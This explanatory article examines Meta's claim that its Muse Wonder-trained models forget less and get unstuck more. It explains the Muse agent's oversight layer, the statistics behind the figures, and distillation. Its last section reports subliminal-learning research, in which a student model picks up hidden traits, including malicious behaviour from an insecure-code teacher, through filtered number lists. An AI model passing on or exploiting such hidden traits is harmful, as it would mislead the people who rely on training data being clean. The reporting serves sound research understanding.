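# Meta's Muse Wonder-trained models and the claim that they forget less

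## Muse, Meta AI and the models behind them

On 6 November 2026 Meta announced new AI models for Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, and Meta AI, a general chatbot. Meta trained these specialized models with the help of Muse Wonder, a larger model it had released in October. It said that in Muse the new models forget important information 2.4 times less and are 67% better at getting unstuck.

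Both figures compare the new models with something older, so judging them requires knowing how Muse works and what it ran on before. The names can be confusing because Meta calls the agent "Muse" and also uses the word for a family of models, each with a second word in its name (Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and others).

### The two products

Muse came out on 8 September 2026, at first only in the United States. Users message it in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, much as they would a person. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send an email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate, and it can also take on open-ended projects, such as adjusting a training plan as the user's circumstances change. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something has changed or when it needs permission, for instance before it buys something.

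Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger server. Each user gets one in Meta's cloud. It holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for connected services, and it has a browser that the user can watch, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user decides which apps Muse may reach and what it may do in them, such as reading mail but not sending it. A separate program, Sentinel, controls access to the internet and to connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval. Axios noted that Meta's executives were aware that people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex, so Muse does lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized without asking again.

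Meta AI is the older and simpler product. In April 2026 it was free to use, and Quartz (2026) reported that Meta planned to bring its new model to Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and its AI glasses within weeks. Users read Meta AI's replies and can correct mistakes on the spot. An agent like Muse acts on its own output, perhaps hours later with nobody watching, so a forgotten detail may lead to a wrong booking. Forgetting therefore does more harm in Muse than in Meta AI, and Meta's two figures describe Muse.

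Many people are already exposed to such errors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse since its launch. That number includes people who never came back, so daily use is a better measure of exposure. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which covered the same call, a quarter of those who adopted Muse use it daily, which would be at least 2.5 million people. Their most common use is shopping, with an average purchase of over $200.

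### Models, agents and memories

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the reply is complete. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these probabilities. Talking to the finished model does not change the weights. A company may use the conversations to train a later version, and Meta may do so with Muse conversations unless the user opts out.

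Apart from its training, the model has only the text in front of it to work with. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one time. Muse Spark accepted up to 262,000 tokens when it came out in April, according to the article *Life After Llama*; that is perhaps 200,000 English words. Six months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave a window of 1 million tokens for Muse Spark Open. A year of someone's messages, emails and web pages can exceed either limit, and even a detail inside the window may have no effect on the reply.

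An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools it can use, such as a browser, a calendar or a mail account. If the model outputs an instruction to open a page, the software opens it, adds the contents to the context window, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called Muse one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company; until then agents had mostly been popular with programmers. A booking can easily take dozens of rounds, and each one pushes the user's original instructions further back in the text.

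Stored memory is the part that lasts from one conversation to the next. It is a record outside the model, for example a file or a database, from which the software copies passages into the context window. One of Meta's own examples for Muse is a dinner party: the agent should recall the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Suppose that the user mentioned in September that one friend cannot eat nuts. For this to help in December, the system must have written the fact down, it must find that fact among everything else in storage and put it into the window, and the model must take account of it when choosing the menu. If any of these steps fails, the user sees the same thing, an assistant that forgot. A better model can reduce such failures, but so can a better search through the stored records with the model left as it was. (Users can also tell Muse to "forget" something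 it has learned. That is deletion on request, a different matter from the forgetting that Meta says it has reduced.)

Muse and Meta AI are names of products, and Meta can replace the model on its servers without changing the app's name or look. It did this with Meta AI in April, when it brought in Muse Spark. Someone who used "Muse" in September and someone who used it in December may therefore have used different models.

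### From Muse Spark to the specialized models

Meta has released models quickly in 2026. The ones that matter here are these:

- 8 April: Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as the first of the Muse family, able to use tools and to coordinate several agents.
- 9 July: Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* described as a model built for agent tasks, with large gains in using tools and computers.
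- By 10 August: Muse Spark 1.2. On that day Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) that Meta had promised to publish this model's weights, so that others could run it themselves.
- 2 September: Muse Spark 1.3, with improvements in coding and agent work.
- 12 October: Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full.
- 15 October: Muse Spark Open, a model with public weights.
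- 6 November: the specialized models for Muse and Meta AI.
- 9 November: Muse Ember, the smallest of the family, which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommended for work that agents repeat all day, such as calling tools and extracting information from documents.

A new model does not automatically retire the older ones. Meta lists Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 together on its site for developers.

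With the October release, Meta announced in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it would use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models for everyone using Muse. The models followed 25 days later, and by then the plan had expanded to include Meta AI.

The same post introduced two terms that matter for the November claims. Meta defines Active Memory as carrying important context about the user across conversations and "actively retrieving the details relevant to the task at hand". It defines Active Focus as continuing to work toward a difficult goal by trying other approaches, working through obstacles and adapting to new information. Under this second definition, the model should also ask for clarification when it needs to and check in with the user before important actions.

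*Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) called Active Memory and Active Focus features that the models add. Most readers will understand the capitalized names that way, but the description makes them sound like components that can be switched on or off. Meta defined both by what the model does and gave no mechanism for either. The missing mechanism matters for Active Memory because a language model by itself carries nothing from one conversation to the next. The first half of Active Memory's definition therefore depends on storage around the model, and an improvement in "memory" may come from the model, from that storage or from both.

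### Who received which model

On 12 October Meta opened Muse Wonder to developers through the Meta Model API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and through Muse Code, its coding product. Only Muse Code subscribers got Muse Wonder Full. Ordinary users of the agent can't use the model through either product, but Meta promised that Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences" in Muse, starting with subscribers, who pay $20 or $100 a month. The specialized models are for general users, including those who don't pay.

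Most people use Muse Wonder only indirectly, through models that Meta trained with its help. Cost is a likely reason. Osmonbekov described Muse as expensive to run, and Zuckerberg said on the October call that it would stay free except for people who want more tokens or more advanced models. With millions of people using a free product every day, Meta has a strong incentive to get as much of the large model's ability as it can from a cheaper one.

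The Muse agent launched in the US in September and had reached Canada by the time of the October call. On 7 December, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced that it was now in the EU. These dates do not show which model answers a given user, and it remains unclear whether the specialized models have reached everyone who uses Muse and Meta AI. Europeans who first set up Muse in December never used the version from before November, so they cannot say from experience whether it forgot more.

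### What Muse ran on before November

At the September launch, Meta said that Muse Spark powered the agent and called it the company's most capable model to date, but gave no version number. The version was probably Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out six days earlier. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the update helped to pave the way for products such as personal agents. This evidence is good but circumstantial, and Meta might well have tested and settled on a slightly older version for a launch to millions of people.

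In *Is Meta's Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?*, the developer Peter James (2026) examined the files on his own Muse virtual machine, where the software records which model each session used. Nearly all of his sessions had run on "Avocado", an internal Meta model. The exception was a session on 21 September, in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, had run on something labelled "azure/muse-special". Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. The identifiers in that session's log had a different format from those in the Avocado sessions, and the log contained encrypted text of a kind that OpenAI uses. James's best guess was an OpenAI model that Meta reached through Azure. He also found a catalogue of about 15 versions of Avocado, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but noted that a model's presence in the catalogue shows only that the software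 can call it.

This evidence is weak because James had only one user's logs from one month, and the labels are Meta's own and may obscure what they refer to. He did not match Avocado to any numbered version of Muse Spark, so his logs cannot confirm that Muse ran on 1.3. It is easier to accept his more general observation that Meta chooses the model on its servers and can send different parts of a job to different models without asking the user. The release of Muse Ember for routine agent work is consistent with this, although Meta's description of that model does not establish that Muse uses it.

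Muse Spark 1.3 is still the best guess for the model most people had before 6 November. But subscribers had priority for Muse Wonder from mid-October, so some may already have had it. They would have been comparing the specialized models with the model that helped to train them.

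## What Meta claimed and what its two figures can mean

Meta's November claims circulated in at least three wordings with different meanings. The company's research account reported a 2.4x reduction in forgetting goal-critical information and a 67% improvement in "getting unstuck as constraints evolve". Zuckerberg wrote about "self correcting and completing everyday tasks". A news summary then shortened this to "67% better task completion".

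### How the claim widened

The research account's 67% is about getting unstuck, so it applies only to tasks in which something went wrong, such as when the restaurant has no table at eight or the user cuts the budget after Muse has found a hotel. Zuckerberg's wording is broader. An agent can correct its own mistakes even when nothing around it has changed, and "completing everyday tasks" includes errands that run smoothly from start to finish. The news summary kept only the part about completing tasks.

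Made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Muse takes on 100 tasks and meets an obstacle in 20. The old version completes 76 of the 80 smooth tasks and gets past 6 of the 20 obstacles, so it finishes 82 tasks. The new version does no better on the smooth tasks but gets past 10 of the 20 obstacles, so it finishes 86. Its success rate at getting unstuck has risen from 30% to 50%, a 67% improvement, but its task completion has improved by only about 5%. Task completion could not have improved by 67% here, because Muse would have had to finish 137 tasks out of 100. The two claims would coincide only if every task had an obstacle.

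The forgetting claim also becomes broader if "goal-critical" is omitted, because the figure covers only information that the task needs. If Muse books the right flight on the right day but ignores the user's preference for an aisle seat, one grader might count that as a goal-critical failure and another might not. A count of everything a user would consider forgotten could be much higher than the count of goal-critical failures, and might have fallen by a different amount.

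Both figures are about Muse. The announcement also covered models for Meta AI, but the figures can't safely be applied to the chatbot. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has fewer obstacles to get past and often less earlier information to use, so the same change of model could affect it quite differently.

### What the short announcements leave out

The short announcements omit the baseline, tasks, sample size and grading method, any of which could change what the figures mean.

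The claim that the new models forget 2.4 times less depends on the baseline they are compared with. The obvious candidate is the model that Muse ran on just before, probably Muse Spark 1.3, but it could also be something older. If Meta improved the memory storage along with the model, the figure measures both changes together. Users would not care which change helped, but the figure would not show what the training achieved on its own.

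A similar problem came up with Muse Wonder in October. Meta had published a leading score for it on SWE-Marathon, a test of work on long software projects. Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026), a Chinese article on the release, pointed out that the competing models had run inside different agent software, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the software it ran in.

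Meta's tasks might have been a sample of what people really ask Muse to do, or a collection of hard cases on which the old version often failed. Hard cases are useful for finding out whether a repair worked, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will notice the difference. If Meta chose them because the old version had failed on them, part of the improvement would appear even without a new model, because some of those failures were bad luck and the old version would do better on a second try.

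Human raters, user complaints and a second language model acting as judge would all give different counts of how often Muse forgets. Complaints, for instance, miss every case that the user didn't notice.

Meta has published such details before, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which describes each benchmark and has appendices on software configurations, sample sizes and confidence intervals. It has disclosed less about its newer internal tests. In Muse Wonder's model card, the paragraph on MemoryBench, Meta's own memory test, omits the number of test items. The Stochastic Parrot pointed this out in *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026). The site is machine-run, but this is a simple observation about a document. Attributing the 2.4 to MemoryBench, or the 67% to FocusBench, Meta's test of persistence, would be a guess.

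### Two senses of "forgetting"

Machine learning researchers already use the word for something else. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the current examples, but the same weights serve many skills. If all the new examples are about booking travel, nothing in the basic procedure prevents an adjustment that makes the model worse at Portuguese. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, after training a small network first on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two. The network rapidly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. Developers now limit the damage by mixing older examples into the new training data, or by restricting changes to the weights that matter most to the old skills.

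Meta's claim concerns an assistant that fails to use something the user told it. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy, and Muse might later order a cake with almonds. The model's weights do not change between the two events. The allergy may be missing from storage, the search may not have found it, or the model may have had it in the context window and failed to use it.

A user can often tell the two apart by repeating the information. If Muse corrects the order after the user writes "remember that Anna can't eat nuts", it had failed to use a fact. A model that has lost its Portuguese will not regain it when reminded that it used to speak the language.

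Intensive training on errands might make Muse much better at taking a friend's allergy into account while damaging a skill the errands never required. Meta's figure of 2.4 would not show that damage, because it counts only failures to use goal-critical information.

### What a 2.4x reduction amounts to

The only sensible reading of "2.4 times less" is that the new failure rate is the old rate divided by 2.4, because subtracting 2.4 times the old rate would give a negative number. One divided by 2.4 is about 0.42, so the new rate is about 42% of the old one, a reduction of about 58%.

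That holds whatever the old rate was. For example, Muse might have forgotten something goal-critical in 24% of the tasks that depend on earlier information and now do so in 10%, or the rate might have fallen from 2.4% to 1%. If a user gives Muse five such tasks a day, the higher rates mean that failures used to happen a little more than once a day and now happen once every two days, so Muse still needs constant watching. At the lower rates, failures used to come about eight days apart and now come 20 days apart, so Muse was already fairly dependable before the improvement.

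The improvement also looks much smaller when measured by successes. Cutting failures from 24% to 10% raises successes from 76% to 90%, an 18% increase. Cutting failures from 2.4% to 1% raises successes from 97.6% to 99%, a 1.4% increase. All of these descriptions are accurate, but when failures are rare, a ratio of failures makes an improvement look far larger than a ratio of successes does, so a company advertising a product has an obvious reason to prefer the ratio of failures.

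The unit of counting matters too. Meta might count forgotten facts or spoiled tasks, and many tasks depend on several facts. Suppose that a dinner invitation depends on five, that Muse forgets each with a probability of 24%, and that these failures are independent of each other. The chance that it gets all five right is 0.76 multiplied by itself five times, about 25%, so 75% of the invitations contain at least one mistake. With a probability of 10% per fact, 41% do. Measured per fact, forgetting has fallen by a factor of 2.4. Measured per invitation, it has fallen by a factor of only 1.8. (At 2.4% and 1% per fact the factor per invitation would be 2.3, so the choice of unit makes little difference when failures are rare.)

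### Three readings of 67%

"A 67% improvement" is more ambiguous, since it could be a relative gain in successes, a relative cut in failures or a difference in percentage points. The table applies each reading to a hypothetical old version that got unstuck 30% of the time when it met an obstacle.

| Reading | Calculation | New success rate | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% more successes | 30% × 1.67 | 50% | a baseline below 60% |
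| 67% fewer failures | 70% of cases failed before; 33% of those still fail | 77% | any baseline with failures |
| 67 percentage points more | 30% + 67 points | 97% | a baseline of 33% or lower |

The limits in the last column exist because no success rate can exceed 100%. An agent that already got unstuck 70% of the time cannot do so 67% more often, but it can cut its failures by 67%, which would raise its success rate to about 90%.

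The 67% is most naturally read as 67% more successes, since people who say that someone has become 67% better at something usually mean that the person succeeds that much more often. A rise of 67 percentage points is hard to believe for one update to a product that Meta had already given to millions of people, because the old version would have failed in at least two thirds of cases and the new one might hardly fail at all. The figure could also mean 67% fewer failures, especially since Meta's other figure is about failures. Or it may measure something other than a success rate, such as an average score with marks for partial progress, or the number of attempts Muse needs before it finds a way around.

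If the first reading is right, the old version of Muse got unstuck less than 60% of the time on Meta's test, and perhaps much less. The new rate is still unknown. A rise from 3% to 5% would also be a 67% improvement, but the new version would still stay stuck 95% of the time.

The two headline figures, 2.4 times and 67%, cannot be compared without knowing what the 67% measures. If it meant fewer failures, it would be a threefold reduction, and so the larger of the two even though 2.4 times looks bigger. If it meant more successes, the two figures would measure different things and have no common scale.

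An agent's rate of getting unstuck can mislead because a new model may also change how often the agent gets stuck. If the old version gets stuck in 30 tasks out of 100 and recovers in 9 of them, its recovery rate is 30% and it fails 21 tasks. If the new version gets stuck in 50 and recovers in 25, its recovery rate is 50%, an improvement of 67%, but it fails 25 tasks. A better model may also avoid the easy obstacles and meet only the hard ones, so that its recovery rate hardly changes although it finishes many more tasks. Giving both versions the same obstacles in a fixed test avoids this problem, but comparing logs of real use before and after the update does not.

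### How far chance could move the figures

Every such ratio comes from a limited number of trials, and another set of trials would have given a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

For a ratio of two failure rates, the usual method works with logarithms, because ratios are lopsided: a halving and a doubling are equally large changes, but 0.5 is much closer to 1 than 2 is. On a logarithmic scale the distances are equal. If the old version fails in *a* of *n* trials and the new one in *b* of *m* separate trials, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

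√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

One takes the natural logarithm of the observed ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the two results back into ratios.

If the old version fails 24 of 100 trials and the new one fails 10 of 100, the ratio is 2.4, its logarithm is 0.875 and the standard error of that logarithm is 0.349. The interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8. The new version is very probably better, but the data are consistent with either a modest improvement or a large one. With ten times as many trials and the same failure rates, the interval narrows to about 1.9 to 3.0.

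The number of failures matters more than the number of trials. Suppose again that each version goes through 1,000 trials, but the old version fails only 24 times and the new one 10. The interval is then about 1.2 to 5.0, slightly wider than with 100 trials and the same number of failures. A company with a fairly reliable product needs very large tests to estimate by what factor the product has become more reliable.

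The same formula works for successes. If the old version got unstuck in 30 of 100 cases and the new one in 50 of 100, the 67% improvement has an interval from about 17% to 138%. With 1,000 cases each and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 49% to 87%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. A thousand trials from 20 users contain less information than a thousand from a thousand users, because one person's requests resemble each other. The true interval would then be wider than the calculated one. If both versions attempt the same tasks, a paired analysis can often give a narrower interval.

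Muse has enough users for Meta to collect thousands of trials, so sampling error may well be small. Selective reporting is probably the bigger problem. Companies track many measures of a product. If a new model were no better than the old one on any of 20 independent measures, one of them would still be expected to fall outside its 95% interval by chance. Publishing only the best results would therefore tend to overstate the improvement. Meta may have chosen its two figures in advance or picked the two most impressive from a longer list, and an interval around either figure wouldn't show which.

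### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta's record gives readers a reason to ask what it tested. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, the last generation of models before the Muse family, and critics soon accused it of training the models on test sets, the questions used in benchmarks. A model that has seen those questions in training may do well by recalling the answers. A Meta AI executive who has since left the company denied the accusation on X, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

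The more damaging problem was that Meta had run some benchmarks on unreleased versions of Llama 4, each tuned for a particular kind of task. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026) on the first Muse Spark, Meta later admitted this, and the public, general version did not perform as well. The best-known case was LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. Its announcement called that version experimental, but many readers thought the high ranking belonged to the model they could download.

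The admission does not show that the executive's denial was false. A company can keep test questions out of its training data and still publish the score of a model that its customers will never get.

The Llama 4 episode is a reason to ask whether the model Meta measured for its November figures is the one that users get. The word "specialized" is no cause for suspicion here, because Meta says it is giving the specialized models to the public in 2026, whereas in 2025 it tested specialized versions and released a different model. But Meta could still have tested the new models under conditions that users do not get, such as more computing time per reply. The people and methods have also changed, since Meta dates a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work to about four months after Llama 4. The episode is poor evidence that the new figures are wrong, though it is a good reason to want details.

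### The case for internal tests

Meta's figures deserve some weight even though they come from its own tests. Muse deals with half-finished conversations, crowded calendars and instructions that the user changes along the way, and a company test built from such material can come much closer to real use than a public benchmark of tidy questions. Meta also has some experience of learning from its users. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), it credited improvements in everyday usability to months of wide use of its coding product and developer service. It did not describe how it turned that experience into tests, so this is only slight support for the idea that its tests reflect real use.

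Public scores can also mislead when developers aim for them. After Meta released Muse Wonder, BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, asked it to build a transparent, animated lava lamp. The model failed, and Huxiu reported the resulting accusation that Meta had optimized it for benchmark questions at the expense of open-ended work. One failed test is very little evidence for that, but Meta itself acknowledged in its October post that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks.

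To study this, Meta plotted the scores of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had targeted in the last stage of training against their scores on untargeted tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, and Meta attributed the difference to larger, stronger base models.

This result shows that Meta knows how to check whether a gain extends beyond the tasks it trained for. It also shows why testing internally doesn't rule out a gain limited to those tasks. If Meta trained the specialized models on the same sort of errands it used to test them, the 2.4 and 67% it claimed in November could be accurate for those errands but too high for everything else people ask Muse to do.

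Privacy is a legitimate reason to publish less. A realistic memory test may contain someone's emails, medical appointments or arguments with relatives, and removing the names does not always make them anonymous. Keeping the test items secret also keeps them out of the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. Neither reason prevents Meta from publishing the number of trials, the failure rates before and after, the name of the older model, the grading rules and a few invented examples in place of real conversations.

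## What training with Muse Wonder can pass on

Meta's statement that it trained the specialized models using Muse Wonder could mean several things. Researchers call the larger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A teacher can help in at least four ways:

- Written answers: the teacher carries out many tasks, and the student trains on the resulting text as it would on text by people. If Muse Wonder books a restaurant in 30 steps, the student learns to predict each step from the earlier ones.
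- Probabilities: the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, including those the teacher did not use.
- Corrections: the student attempts the task itself, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each point of that attempt.
- Tasks and grades: the teacher writes practice tasks or grades the student's attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely.

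In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, probabilities or corrections. A student that receives only tasks and grades doesn't copy the teacher and could surpass it at those tasks.

Meta has not confirmed using any of these methods for the specialized models. In October it wrote only that it would use Muse Wonder to develop them. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes Muse Glimmer, a small open model from August 2026, as distilled from Muse Spark. Meta therefore has experience with distillation and probably used some form of it again, perhaps together with tasks generated by Muse Wonder.

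Training can pass on habits, such as writing down an allergy when the user mentions it and looking it up before ordering food. What a particular user has told Muse is stored outside the model, so no training method can pass it on.

### Distillation step by step

Suppose that Muse is writing a message that begins "I ordered Anna a dessert without", and that the user mentioned her allergy earlier. The teacher and the student both receive the whole conversation up to this point, and each computes probabilities for the next word:

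| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| nuts | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| almonds | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cream | 0.1 | 0.2 |

(Real models spread the probability over a far larger vocabulary. Muse Glimmer's has about 202,000 tokens.)

The training software then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the teacher's probability for a word x and Q(x) is the student's, it is

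D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words. In the example this gives

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The sum is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. It is never negative, though individual terms can be, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. This sum is the loss that training tries to reduce.

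Next, the software calculates how to change the student. A model gives each word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For this loss, the slope with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.2 for "nuts" and +0.1 for each of the others. Subtracting these slopes from the scores would change the student's probabilities to about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and reduce the loss to 0.036. In practice the software changes the weights, and in much smaller steps, because the same weights also affect the student's output on every other text. It repeats this for billions of tokens.

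A student trained on written answers gets only the word the teacher produced, not the probability of each possible word. If the teacher gives "nuts" a probability of 70% and "cream" 10%, about one answer in ten will use "cream" and push the student the wrong way. When the text is an unfiltered sample from the teacher, these pushes average out to the same direction as training on the probabilities, so using the probabilities directly gives the same training signal with less noise. Outsiders often have access only to a model's text, but Meta owns Muse Wonder and can use its probabilities as well.

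The probabilities a model gives to words it doesn't choose also carry information. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed this in 2015 with handwritten digits. They trained a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities on images of every digit except 3. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test, although it had seen none in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to certain 2s and 8s.

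When the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, developers often reverse the formula and compute D(Q‖P), which is about 0.092 in the example. This version heavily penalizes the student for giving a high probability to words that the teacher rates very unlikely. That suits an agent, because one absurd action can ruin a booking.

### Why Meta might serve a different model

Meta charges developers $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR that drew on Meta's price list. Muse Spark 1.3 costs $1.25 and $4.25.

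At these prices, an errand in which the agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs $0.90 with Muse Wonder and $0.27 with Muse Spark 1.3. If 2.5 million people, roughly Muse's daily users in October, each ordered one such errand a day, the difference would be about $570 million a year.

These prices may not reflect Meta's costs, since Meta may earn a large margin on one model and lose money on the other. The example also leaves out the discount for text that the model has recently processed ($0.20 per million tokens for Muse Wonder), which is large for an agent that rereads the same conversation at every step. Still, Muse Wonder is very likely considerably more expensive to run. It is probably slower too, since Meta recommends the Spark models for work where speed matters.

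Training a student is also expensive, but Meta pays for it only once. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that distillation uses computing power more efficiently than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will teach several students, but usually not if the developer has to train a teacher for a single student. Meta already had Muse Wonder and wanted models for two products, so distillation suits it well. The specialized models are therefore probably smaller than Muse Wonder, though Meta has not published their size.

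### What students keep and what they lose

Students can keep most of a teacher's ability on problems with a definite answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (weights), and trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
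|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student was about a twentieth of R1's size and came within ten points of it on both tests. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model without R1's examples, and that model reached only 47% in mathematics. The smallest student kept much less of R1's performance. The science questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25%.

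A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. Busbridge and colleagues found that this happens past a certain point, because the student is too limited to imitate the teacher. Yuetai Li and colleagues also found in 2025 that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions, or from a weaker teacher, than from a strong teacher's long reasoning. The specialized models are probably much larger than that, so this may not have been a problem for Meta.

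Small losses in accuracy add up on long tasks. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time, its student does so 98% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task. The teacher would complete about 55% of 60-step tasks and the student about 30%, though a test of single steps would show little difference between them. Real agents can often undo a mistake, which narrows the gap, but only if the student has also learned how to recover.

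A student trained on written answers may not learn to recover from mistakes. If Muse Wonder seldom clicks the wrong button, its transcripts contain few examples of what to do after a wrong click, and the student will make that mistake more often than Muse Wonder does. Corrections address this because the student trains on situations that its own mistakes produced. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's outputs and solved 55% of the AIME 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while corrections from a teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These were maths problems, so the numbers do not transfer to travel bookings, but the reason corrections help applies to any task with many steps. A 67% gain in getting unstuck would be harder to explain if Meta used Muse Wonder only to write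 example answers than if it used corrections or graded practice.

Some direct evidence about agents comes from Minki Kang and colleagues, who also in 2025 trained small models on complete runs of a larger agent, including its searches and the code it executed. On eight sets of factual and mathematical questions, the small models were competitive with models of the next size up that had learned only from written reasoning. However, most such questions take far fewer steps than a task like planning a wedding.

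Unfamiliar tasks are harder. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a model that navigated city streets. Its instructions used compass directions in training, then left and right in the test. The model's accuracy under the changed rule started at 80.8%. Further training on worked solutions cut it to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. A student that copies a teacher's answers trains in the same way as the model given worked solutions, though those solutions did not come from a larger model. Later that year Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues found, in a card game and a puzzle, that much of this weakness came from using the same instructions throughout training. Models that trained on varied instructions and saw the reasoning behind each answer coped much better with changed rules. So whether the specialized models can handle an unusual task depends heavily on how varied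 Meta's training tasks were.

A student can also lose skills it already had. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measured this by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards. An average score can hide such losses, since a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same average. Larger models forgot less. Training in reasoning caused about as much forgetting as training to follow instructions, but it produced more new correct answers. With large amounts of training data, no single factor explained how much a model forgot.

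Distillation can also repair this kind of loss. In October 2025 the company Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on internal company documents, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original model as a teacher to correct the new one, which raised the score to 83% while preserving what the model had learned from the documents. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a single model as both teacher and student, giving it a worked example only when it acted as the teacher. The model forgot much less while learning new skills than it did with ordinary training on the examples. Meta could use such methods to protect the older abilities of its specialized models, but it has not said whether it did.

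Muse Glimmer, which was distilled from Muse Spark, is the closest known precedent at Meta. Meta compared it with two open models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer led on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, with 75.5 against 62.5 for the better of the two, and on a test of reasoning over long documents, with 80.0 against 73.3. It trailed Qwen on operating a computer, with 65.9 against 75.6. A distilled model can therefore be strong for its size in some of the skills that Muse needs and weaker in others. The comparison leaves out Muse Spark, so it does not show how much of Muse Spark's ability Muse Glimmer kept. Meta says only that Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark.

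### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on the result. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

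Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The team trained another teacher on insecure computer code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This teacher also produced lists of numbers, and the team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

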